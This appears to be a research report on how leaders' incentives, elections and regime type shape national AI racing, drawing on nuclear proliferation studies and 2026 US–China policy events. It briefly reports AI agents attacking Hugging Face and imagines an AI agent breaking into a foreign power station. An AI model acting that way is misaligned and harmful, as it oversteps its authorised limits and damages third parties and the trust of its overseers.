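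These results are compatible. The first three polls measured AI against other issues, while the exit poll let people call several things important. A voter worried about bills would name the cost of living as her most important issue, and might also call data centres a major factor because she thinks they raise the price of electricity.

Many candidates who opposed data centres won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which have many data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI boosters, but that figure is hard to interpret without the share of boosters among those who won.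 If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if their position had no effect on the result.

CBS News (2026) described the 2026 election as a referendum on Trump, in which voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. According to another CBS News report, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

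Some survey researchers think that data centres helped the Democrats. They surveyed 1,000 American adults in August and found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). But Democratic candidates had spent months attacking data centres, so some people may have opposed data centres because they already preferred the Democrats.

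Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost to Gina Hinojosa after a late change of position on data centres. He had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development" but later paused new data centres, a pause that Hinojosa said existed "in name only". Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centres, and he won. Two results in a strongly Democratic year are very weak evidence, but Abbott's loss fits Tomz's finding that politicians lose support when they are inconsistent.

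None of this shows that voters reward caution about dangerous AI. When the August survey asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A president could satisfy most of these people by moving data centres to the desert and paying for their power, without making any AI system safer.

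The elections were also a poor test of whether voters punish a leader for falling behind, because the United States was ahead. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, voters turn against a peaceful leader only when the rival is aggressive. In 2026 an American candidate could promise to stop data centres without having to explain a Chinese lead. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, said voters were angry because the world seemed to be moving faster and out of their control. If a Chinese system had disrupted American hospitals in October, the same anger might have produced a demand to catch up.

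Leaders may respond to blame they expect as well as blame they already see in the polls. Suppose a president thinks there is a 20% chance that China will take an obvious lead before the next election, and that this would cut her party's chance of winning by 0.5. Her expected loss is then 0.1, half of the large-coalition leader's original G, even if polls don't show it. Sputnik and the missile gap gave Eisenhower's successors good reason to think this way.

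Trump pressed on despite the election result. Within days he threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres overseas, according to Talking Points Memo. He may have been thinking of jobs or national security, but the threat would also make sense if he thought voters would eventually forgive him more easily for a data centre than for losing the AI race to China.

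## Democracies, party regimes and personal rule compared

If leaders' need to stay in office shapes the AI race, countries that remove their leaders in different ways should race differently. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, for example, face no contest like the American elections of 2026. Nuclear weapons provide the longest record for testing this. About twenty governments have tried to build them since 1945, including democracies, party regimes, juntas and personal dictatorships.

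### Why a personal ruler might want the bomb

For years researchers thought that regime type made little difference to whether a country sought nuclear weapons. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way in 2004, and Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke in 2007, found no clear link between a country's democracy score and its pursuit of the bomb. Theories also conflicted. Some scholars argued that democracies were less likely to seek the bomb because they trust one another and find secret programmes hard to hide. Others argued that elected governments pander to voters who like the bomb, as many do in India, Pakistan and France.

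In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) depart from Way's earlier view and argue that previous studies missed the effect of regime type on the pursuit of nuclear weapons because they grouped all dictatorships together. A personalist ruler has more to gain from nuclear weapons than other leaders and fewer people to stop him.

Such a ruler has good reason to fear a foreign invasion, because he often abuses his own people and threatens his neighbours. The usual protection is a strong army, but its generals could overthrow him. Saddam Hussein restricted contact between his senior officers so tightly that Iraqi commanders could hardly plan or train together. Nuclear weapons can also deter an invasion, and the scientists who build them are much less likely to stage a coup. A finished bomb also discourages foreign sabotage, since a collapsing regime might lose control of its warheads. Way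 and Weeks add that many personalist rulers are narcissists who see national achievements as their own, though this is harder to test.

No legislature or party committee can force a personalist ruler to give up a nuclear programme because it costs too much. North Korea kept funding its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved. Sanctions may help such a ruler, because he can blame foreigners for the country's problems. But Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions destabilise personalist dictators more than party or military ones, perhaps because personalist dictators rely on foreign income to pay their supporters. Way and Weeks reply that other dictators may risk sanctions only when they are sure of support at home, which would make them look better able to survive sanctions than they are.

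Dictators can also learn from what happened to others. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both ended their nuclear programmes and later lost their regimes and their lives. According to the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics*, their fates may give authoritarian leaders a more personal interest in nuclear weapons.

### What the nuclear data show

Way and Weeks measured personal rule with eight questions from research by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the top party body was a rubber stamp. For the years after 1999 they used an update of her data. They ran every test with two lists of nuclear programmes because historians disagree about some of them. Only one list counts Egypt and Libya as having sought the bomb.

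In a draft of the article, also called *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) found that personalist regimes were seeking the bomb in 5.4% or 7% of their years in power between 1946 and 2009, depending on the list, compared with 2.7% or 2.1% for all other regimes.

Personalist countries may differ from others in ways that also affect their interest in the bomb. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. They controlled for how long a country had gone without a nuclear programme and for its number of neighbouring countries, a rough measure of danger. Their largest tests covered 188 countries and nearly 8,000 country-years, and excluded countries once they had a bomb.

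The main tests did not adjust for past wars, although most earlier studies had. Personalist rulers start more conflicts, so adjusting for conflict would remove part of the effect of personal rule. Adjusting for a country's number of neighbours doesn't raise this problem, because a ruler can't easily change it.

In the simplest analysis, the odds that a personalist regime was seeking the bomb were about 11 times those of other regimes on one list and 25 times on the other. After the researchers adjusted for military and economic strength and left out very small economies, the ratios fell to about five and six. Most of that fall came from missing economic data after 2000, when Libya gave up its programme and North Korea tested a bomb. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

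Long, unsuccessful programmes could also exaggerate the result. Libya alone contributes 33 years of seeking the bomb on one list. Way and Weeks therefore ran a second test, a Cox model, which estimates how likely a country is to start a programme in a given year if it has not already done so. Personalist regimes were 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to start one. This test measures leaders' decisions better, but it relies on only 17 starts on one list and 15 on the other. In four of the eight versions, the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

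The main result held with measures of military rivalry instead of neighbours, with each country compared only with itself, and with North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya left out. Dictatorships without personal rule did not differ significantly from democracies. If the same is true of AI, China's behaviour should depend less on whether it holds elections than on whether anyone in the party can restrain Xi.

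The result depends partly on how Way and Weeks classified individual rulers. They counted Mao's China and Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist, while Geddes classified both as party regimes. Democratic governments also started nuclear programmes, in Australia, Britain, France, India and Israel.

### Former rebels and trading coalitions

Some of the effect could come from the kind of person who becomes a dictator, not from the lack of checks on his power. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) examined whether each of 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 had ever taken part in a rebellion against a state. Fuhrmann and Horowitz argue that former rebels value independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and are more willing to take risks. For example, Mao wanted a Chinese bomb partly because he feared that countries without one would have to obey those with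 one.

In a logistic regression, a former rebel who had just taken office had a 25% chance of seeking nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 4% for a similar new leader without that past. The chance is highest just after a leader takes office. In the raw data for the 1980s, the shares were 8.4% for former rebels and 2.2% for other leaders.

The rebel effect remained when Fuhrmann and Horowitz adjusted for personalist regimes. Personalist regimes still had nearly three times the odds of seeking nuclear weapons, but this was significant only at the 10% level. That suggests some of the effect of personal rule comes from the rulers' backgrounds, but doesn't prove it, because the test also adjusted for trade and treaty membership, which a personalist ruler can influence.

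Fuhrmann and Horowitz define a rebel broadly. Of the 41 leaders who sought nuclear weapons, they classify 29 as former rebels, but 14 of those governed France or Yugoslavia, where many politicians had resisted the German occupation in the Second World War. They report that leaving out all the French leaders does not significantly change the results.

Xi and Putin have no such past, though Xi's father fought in the Chinese revolution. The research may be more useful for explaining why some governments insist on building their own AI rather than relying on an ally's. A leader who distrusts military guarantees might also distrust a foreign company that could switch off its service.

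In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), the political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders whose supporters gain from foreign trade avoid the bomb, because sanctions would hurt the people who keep them in office. Leaders who favour a closed economy lose less from sanctions and can use the bomb as a nationalist symbol. In Fuhrmann and Horowitz's main test, countries that traded more were less likely to seek the bomb, but again the result was significant only at the 10% level.

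AI may reverse Solingen's pattern. Building the most advanced systems requires imported chips, foreign customers and engineers who could work elsewhere, so leaders who closed their economies would find it harder to compete. The leaders most willing to race might then be those whose supporters depend on trade. So far this is only an inference from her theory.

### Starting a programme and finishing it

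Personalist dictators are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them, according to *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a Washington Post article by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed scientists and former officials from Iraq and Libya. She writes that those who succeed may become more dangerous.

These rulers weaken the state to keep power in their own hands, but they need it to run a difficult technical project. Saddam split Iraq's government into competing parts, yet the country came close to a breakthrough before the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its nuclear weapons programme. Gaddafi dismantled much of Libya's government, and his programme failed badly. In both countries, weak institutions made it hard for the leader to find out what his scientists were doing.

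Russia's AI programme may have a similar problem. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 technology workers, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. They left after Putin invaded Ukraine and began conscripting reservists. A ruler who can start a war without anyone's approval may lose the people he needs to build advanced AI.

### Four kinds of dictatorship

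Jessica Weeks, Way's co-author, has also studied how dictatorships behave in military disputes. She classifies them by whether insiders can remove the leader and whether civilians or soldiers are in charge.

| | Insiders can remove the leader | Insiders cannot remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in charge | Machine: the Soviet Union under Khrushchev | Boss: Stalin, Saddam Hussein |
| Soldiers in charge | Junta: Argentina in the early 1980s | Strongman: Idi Amin in Uganda |

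Weeks's classification challenges selectorate theory, which predicts supporters' loyalty from the size of the winning coalition relative to the selectorate (W/S). On that measure, the Soviet Union hardly changed between Stalin and Khrushchev, because the same party ruled and a few men at the top chose the leader. Yet nobody removed Stalin, while Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out in 1964. Weeks argues that insiders can punish a leader when their careers do not depend on him and he does not control the security police. She also argues that supporters differ in what they want, since military officers tend to be readier than civilians to use force.

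Weeks's article *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more warlike than democracies. Her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) also found that bosses and strongmen started more disputes than democracies, were more likely to lose them and were more likely to keep power after a defeat. Juntas also started more disputes but were not significantly more likely to lose.

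Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) discussed the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. Alexander Downes objected that some civilian leaders answer to the army, which may push them towards war, citing the German Empire and Egypt in 1967. Alex Weisiger pointed out that the Gulf monarchies do not fit the four types and suggested that communist ideology might explain some of the results. Both problems matter when applying the book to the AI race, because the United Arab Emirates is a monarchy and China is a communist state.

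Weeks generally counts China after 1976 as a machine. Dan Reiter concluded from this that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. By the same reasoning, Chinese leaders would be about as cautious with AI as elected ones. But Reiter wrote in January 2016, before Xi removed the presidential term limit.

### War effort and military budgets

In 2004 the inventors of selectorate theory tested its predictions about war on data from up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. Leaders with large coalitions avoided wars unless their odds of winning were very good, while leaders with small coalitions fought whatever the odds. Leaders with large coalitions were also selective about smaller disputes, though less so.

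The tests also supported the argument that large-coalition leaders try harder in war. Democracies increased their effort more than autocracies when a war did not end quickly, and they reduced their forces more slowly afterward. An American president might therefore spend more in a long AI race than in a short one. But the study compared coalitions by size and did not separate Weeks's machines from her bosses. If Weeks is right, the leaders who choose wars carelessly may mainly be those whom nobody can remove.

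Studies of peacetime budgets seem to contradict the finding on war effort. Blum (2020) estimates that becoming a democracy cut a country's defence spending by about 10% in a simple comparison and by about 20% using instrumental variables, which are meant to separate the effect of democracy from other causes. Another study, covering up to 112 countries from 1960 to 2000, found that democracies spent a smaller share of national income on the military than autocracies.

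The two sets of results can both be true. Democracies may prefer to spend on schools and hospitals until a war starts, and then spend heavily to win it. Elected leaders' AI budgets may likewise depend on whether voters see the race as a war.

Military spending also varies among dictatorships. Bove and Brauner (2016), in *The demand for military expenditure in authoritarian regimes*, studied 64 dictatorships between 1960 and 2000. Their evidence is consistent with military regimes spending the most on their armed forces and personalist regimes the least. Other researchers studied all autocracies between 1950 and 2000 and found modest differences between regime types after accounting for the age of the regime and how far it restricted political participation.

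If Bove and Brauner are right, personalist rulers spend the least on armies yet are the most likely to seek nuclear weapons. This fits Way and Weeks's argument that such rulers want protection from foreign threats without strengthening their own generals. AI that defends computer networks or guides drones could serve the same purpose, so a personalist ruler who spends little on his army might still spend heavily on AI.

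### American, Chinese and Russian policy

The United States, China and Russia are the usual examples of a democracy, a party regime and a personalist regime. The American evidence comes mainly from President Trump's orders and his AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Chinese evidence includes Xi's speech to the Politburo on 25 April 2025, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, and the party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. Putin revised Russia's national AI strategy in February 2024.

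| Part of race posture | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Mostly private. Companies announced the $500 billion Stargate data centre project at the White House in January 2025. | Private and state money. The third chip fund began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan. The five-year proposals call for "extraordinary measures" on chips and other key technologies. | The 2024 strategy aims for one exaflop of supercomputing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. |
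| Speed | The Action Plan removes rules that slow companies down. A December 2025 order tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. | "AI Plus" aims for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. | In November 2025 Putin ordered a national task force to develop Russian generative AI. |
| Accident risk | In January 2025 Trump revoked the order that made developers share safety test results. | Since August 2023 public chatbots have needed a security assessment. In April 2025 Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems. | Since 2024 companies testing AI under relaxed rules have had to insure against harm. |
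| Agreement to limits | Agreed with China in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025. | Made the same nuclear commitment and signed the Paris statement. Proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. | Voted in December 2024 against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, with Belarus and North Korea. |

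An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. El Capitan, a single American supercomputer, reached 1.7 exaflops in November 2024, more than Russia's 2030 target for the whole country. A poor country under sanctions would probably have a small programme whoever governed it, so Russia's low spending is weak evidence about the effects of personal rule.

American policy on accident risk changed greatly in January 2025, when a new president took office. The political system had not changed, so regime type does not determine a country's policy on this risk. But an election made the change possible, and Chinese policy has been steadier under one leader.

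China's policy documents focus more on using AI widely than on building the most powerful system first. "AI Plus" covers science, industry, consumer products, public services and government, and it mentions the danger of models that make things up or whose reasoning nobody can follow. The five-year proposals call for China to lead in applying AI in industry and to improve the laws that govern AI. In his April 2025 speech, Xi also called for self-reliance in chips and basic software. A party that bases its authority on economic growth has reasons to prefer wide use of AI, but so does any government with a large manufacturing industry.

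Safety policies are hard to compare. China's rules for chatbots are stricter than American federal ones, but they mostly protect the party from embarrassing answers. Testing a model for forbidden political opinions may not reveal whether it can hack into hospital computers. Neither country publishes how much accident risk it accepts in military AI.

Russia's vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons is consistent with Weeks's argument that leaders without effective insiders are more willing to use force. But Russia was using drones in Ukraine at the time, and India, a democracy, had voted against a similar resolution the year before. One example of each regime type is not enough to separate the effect of the regime from the effects of wealth, war and geography.

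### Who uses AI?

Comparisons of many countries should be more reliable than a comparison of three, but they mostly measure the use of AI, not its development. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world. The share was 61% in Singapore and 28% in the United States. China, a party regime, was well behind the leading democracies at about 16%. Microsoft calculated these figures partly from data on its own users, so it may have underestimated use in China, where people mostly use Chinese services.

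Wealth and internet access probably explain more than regime type, and richer countries also tend to buy more surveillance AI.

Foreign suppliers can also change the effect of regime type. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann studied the spread of armed drones between 1994 and 2019. They found that dictatorships became more likely than democracies to seek armed drones only after about 2011, when China began exporting them to governments that the United States had turned down. If the same happens with AI, a personalist ruler whose own engineers have left could still buy a capable system without overcoming the weakness that stopped Gaddafi.

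### Personal rule inside parties and democracies

Regimes can also become more personal. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright calculated that personalist regimes rose from 23% of dictatorships in 1988 to about 40% in the mid-2010s.

China has moved toward personal rule. In 2018 its legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader. He has also removed many senior commanders, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general. On Way and Weeks's questions, China would now score higher on the treatment of officers than it did twenty years ago, but still low on others, since Xi has not named a relative as his heir. The most important question, whether the Politburo can refuse him anything, is almost impossible to answer from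 outside.

In the illustrative race, suppose a Chinese leader gained 0.2 from winning (G) and lost 0.4 from a disaster (L), because his colleagues would remove him after one. He would choose a risk of G/(2L), or 0.25. If he no longer had to fear his colleagues, L might fall to 0.1 but G only to 0.15, since he would still worry about foreign attack. He would then choose a risk of 0.75. If G and L fell by the same proportion, his risk would not change. Personal rule would therefore make a leader more reckless only if it protected him more from disaster than from defeat.

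Personal rule may also make policy less predictable. A party regime has to persuade many officials before it changes course, while a personalist ruler can decide alone. Gaddafi sought nuclear weapons for three decades and gave up the effort in 2003. Xi could in principle accept limits on AI just as suddenly, but other governments would have to wonder whether he might also drop them without warning.

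Elected leaders can also come to rule more personally. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright argue that democracy suffers most when a leader's party exists mainly to promote the leader, because its politicians owe him their careers and will not restrain him. Weeks finds the same dependence in personalist dictatorships, although an elected leader still has to face courts and voters.

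Trump has personally made some decisions on AI that would normally go through officials. In August 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell one type of chip to China if the government received 15% of the revenue, and in December he allowed sales of a more powerful chip for a 25% share. Congress had less influence over these deals than over a law such as the CHIPS Act. The deals support the prediction that personal rule makes policy easier to bargain over and harder to foresee. They do not fit a simple prediction that it speeds up a country's own AI programme, because they did not make American AI riskier and may have helped China's.

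### From the bomb to AI

The nuclear evidence is an imperfect guide to AI because governments build nuclear weapons, while companies build most AI. Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that has made a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without its leader's support. American companies began developing advanced AI without seeking a president's approval. A leader's political interests may therefore have less influence on whether an AI programme begins than on whether the government speeds it up, restrains it or takes control of it.

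AI also has large civilian uses. A nuclear weapons programme costs money and can bring sanctions, so a leader's supporters have reasons to object, and a ruler who can ignore them is more likely to go ahead. An AI programme can bring profits, jobs and better public services, so party officials and voters who would block a nuclear programme might welcome it. That would make the difference between personalist regimes and others smaller than it was for nuclear weapons.

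Some of the personal ruler's reasons for wanting the bomb apply better to AI. He would still like protection that doesn't depend on his generals, and AI can help him against opponents at home long before it could deter a foreign army. The link between personal rule and failed projects may also apply to AI, since companies need engineers who can report bad news without fear. North Korea shows that a determined ruler can get the bomb after decades of trying, but a slow AI programme might never catch up because the best systems improve every few months.

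The nuclear studies provide the least evidence about accidents, because they record which governments sought the bomb but not how carefully they built or tested it. Elected governments were not always careful. In the 1950s the United States sent its own soldiers towards the sites of nuclear explosions in Nevada, as the Soviet Union did at Totskoye in 1954.

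## Political survival or national interest: the 2026 dispute over slowing down

A government may race on AI simply because its rivals do, no matter who leads it. In the second half of 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had to decide how to respond. They may have done what they thought best for their countries or what best protected their own positions. The order of events gives some evidence of which motive guided them.

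### The case for treating a state as one player

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that no higher authority protects states, so competition pushes them to copy whatever makes their rivals strong. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite political systems, yet each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. If AI matters as much to national power as nuclear weapons did, an elected president and an unelected party leader should end up with similar AI policies, and how each stays in office would explain little about them.

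A model with one decision-maker per country also needs less information, because it leaves out individual leaders' gains, losses and rewards, which nobody has measured.

National-interest models can also be tested, which makes them useful. Roussel and colleagues predict that states will find a pause more attractive as they grow more afraid of losing control of superintelligence. That prediction would be wrong if governments grew more worried but kept racing just as hard.

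Leaders' motives, by contrast, can explain almost anything after the event. If Trump refuses safety rules, the explanation can be that he is pleasing donors, and if he accepts them, that he is pleasing voters. This flexibility weakens the survival account when a more specific account predicts his choice correctly. Suppose a refusal is 80% likely if the national-interest account is right and 50% likely if the survival account is right. Someone who began by thinking the two accounts equally likely should, after a refusal, think the national-interest account about 62% likely.

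Even people who think domestic politics matters need the simpler model, which treats the state as a single actor. The political scientist James Fearon noted in 1998 that one way to define a domestic explanation of foreign policy is as a departure from what a unitary state would have done. Measuring a leader's political bias requires a similar baseline, since nobody can say that a leader takes twice the risk the country prefers without estimating how much risk the country prefers.

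### Where the two accounts differ

The simpler national-interest model is preferable unless a political-survival model predicts something different. The two make the same predictions when a danger threatens both the country and its leader, and different ones when the stakes change for only one of them. For example, an election can suddenly change what a leader stands to gain or lose without making AI any more dangerous. A secret report about a dangerous system can raise the stakes for the country without affecting a leader whom nobody would blame.

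| What happens | If leaders follow the national interest | If leaders follow political survival |
|---|---|---|
| A rival catches up, but voters don't notice | Policy changes | Policy hardly changes |
| Officials secretly learn that AI is more dangerous than they thought | The government becomes more careful | The leader becomes more careful only if an accident would bring blame |
| A public accident tells experts nothing new | Policy stays the same | The leader responds visibly and points to somebody else |
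| The leader's side loses an election while the race stands still | Policy stays the same | Policy moves towards the groups the leader now needs |

These tests are imperfect. A change of policy after an election doesn't prove that a leader acted out of self-interest, because the new leader may sincerely disagree with the last one about the national interest.

National-interest models can also rely on unstated assumptions about politics. As evidence that states increasingly fear superintelligence, Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe. But public fear changes a government's policy only if its leaders share that fear or have a reason to care what the public thinks.

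Trump is a hard case for testing whether political survival explains a leader's choices, because he cannot run again. The groups that can still protect him and his party want different things, so anyone explaining his choices this way has to say which group matters most before looking at what he did. If voters mattered most, we would expect him to have sounded cautious before the midterm elections of 3 November; if AI companies did, to have done what they asked; and if Congress did, to have changed course only after the Democrats won it.

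### The calls to slow down

A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call, according to the Financial Express article *'China has no guardrails'*.

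Amodei's call for restraint was surprising because he had wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", in a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote. His warning is better evidence of danger than a lifelong critic's would be, because he once favoured racing. But as the head of a leading company, he might also benefit from a slowdown that kept competitors behind it.

The letter and the essay were not government decisions, so they are equally consistent with both accounts. They matter because they gave Trump a reason to reassess the danger. Dated records of the technical and intelligence briefings he received between July and September would show whether he did.

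### Trump rejects guardrails

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said he did not want to give up America's edge over China. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rules, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By 14 September he was saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported. That month, in a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took on stage, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

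The national-interest account fits this step better than most versions of the survival account. Trump gave China as his reason, and the best Chinese models were only months behind. With the election seven weeks away, a president chasing votes would have sounded more worried about AI. In *Trump's Angry New Tirades on AI Wreck GOP Midterm Strategy*, a podcast from the left-leaning New Republic, Sargent (2026) argued that Trump was undermining Republican attempts to appear concerned about AI.

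Trump was also not simply doing what AI companies wanted, since several of their leaders had just asked for a slower pace. Nvidia had more to lose from a slowdown because it sells chips to companies throughout the race, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was advising the president. But choosing Nvidia as the supporter who mattered after seeing what Trump did is the kind of explanation that defenders of the unitary-actor model criticize.

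Trump may also have believed what he said, in which case he would have raced even if he had considered only the national interest. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, thought Trump's position was softer than it sounded. He said that the threats were real and that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). To tell conviction from political calculation, historians would need to know whether Trump's private instructions to officials were as dismissive as his speeches.

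### Talking to China

The dialogue with China grew out of the AI safety agreement the two governments reached in Beijing in May, before the dispute over slowing down. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former American officials' view that such talks would teach Washington about China's advances and weaknesses. Negotiators also discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026).

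On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). A day later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's statement still called the talks an AI dialogue.

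A warning channel is in both countries' interests, because an American AI agent that broke into a Chinese power station could look like a deliberate attack. It also gives both leaders something to announce at a summit and requires them to give up almost nothing. The political-survival and national-interest accounts therefore fit the announcement about equally well, but the national-interest account fits the timing better. The talks began before the letter and continued after the election, so neither the letter nor the election can explain why they started.

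How a government uses the channel would be better evidence of its motives than the announcement. A government acting in the national interest would report an embarrassing accident that its rival needed to know about, even if the public never heard of it. A leader who mainly wanted credit would often talk about the channel but rarely use it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

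The survival account fits the accord slightly better. A president who wanted to be seen to act without slowing the companies down would find a voluntary accord attractive five weeks before an election. After the next accident, he could also blame the companies for breaking their word. The national interest does not easily explain why companies are free to ignore the outside auditors if Trump thought the danger was serious, or why the accord needed auditors at all if he thought it was a hoax.

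There is still a reasonable case that the agreement serves the national interest. Congress might take years to pass a law, while the companies could start hiring auditors at once, and a flexible agreement would do less harm to America's position against China. Aronoff (2026) was less charitable in her New Republic article, *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*.

Earlier drafts of the accord would help settle the question, especially if they showed who removed any penalties and why. The government's response to a bad audit would also help. If officials pressed a company to fix a serious fault that the public didn't know about, they would be doing more than managing blame.

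On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Four days after the two governments announced their dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The two positions are compatible because warning a rival about accidents doesn't require shared rules, but the remark shows how little the dialogue committed him to.

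### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and asked him to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead. Clayton, a lawyer with no background in the technology industry, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Under its charter, it also had to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents.

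Putting the intelligence chief in charge makes sense if the main purpose is to compete with China. The reporting deadline, around the start of February 2027, also pushed any hard choices past the election, though 120 days is an ordinary length for such a review. Trump also told the force to consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies, which could be meant to gather useful opinions or to reassure voters. These decisions fit national interest and political survival equally well as explanations.

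The report itself should be more revealing. If the national interest guided the force, its recommendations should match the intelligence agencies' assessments of Chinese progress and of the danger of accidents. If political survival guided it, they should match what Trump needed from Congress in early 2027, even where that conflicted with the assessments.

### After the midterms

The Democrats' victory in November was the closest thing to a clean test of whether political survival or national interest drove Trump's stance, because it weakened his position without obviously changing China's capabilities or the danger of AI. In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, he said he did not mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He still refused any rule that would put the United States in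 "a deep second position" behind China, which he claimed had no guardrails.

Trump's view of the race had hardly changed. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), he said China was about a year behind and the danger of AI was "not nearly as real" as people claimed. The political survival explanation therefore fits better here than the national interest one, specifically the version in which Trump responds to Congress.

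But the change was small. Trump had already accepted the need for some regulation in September, and six weeks before the vote Thune had described him as open to persuasion. He also blamed the defeat on the war with Iran, petrol prices and Israel, not on AI. If he believed that, he had no electoral reason to change his AI policy, although he would still need Democratic votes to pass a law. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

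Investors seem to have expected the election to affect policy. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5% on 5 November, and the Bulgarian report *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* (Vesti.bg) linked the drop to fears of tighter AI rules. The drop could also reflect expectations about taxes or trade. It is better evidence of what investors expected from a Democratic Congress than of Trump's motives.

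Trump's response to a safety bill would be the best evidence. If Democrats pass safety rules in 2027, signing them while China is still close behind would support the survival explanation, while vetoing them and accepting the political damage would support the national-interest explanation.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the chip restrictions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a broader account, saying that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

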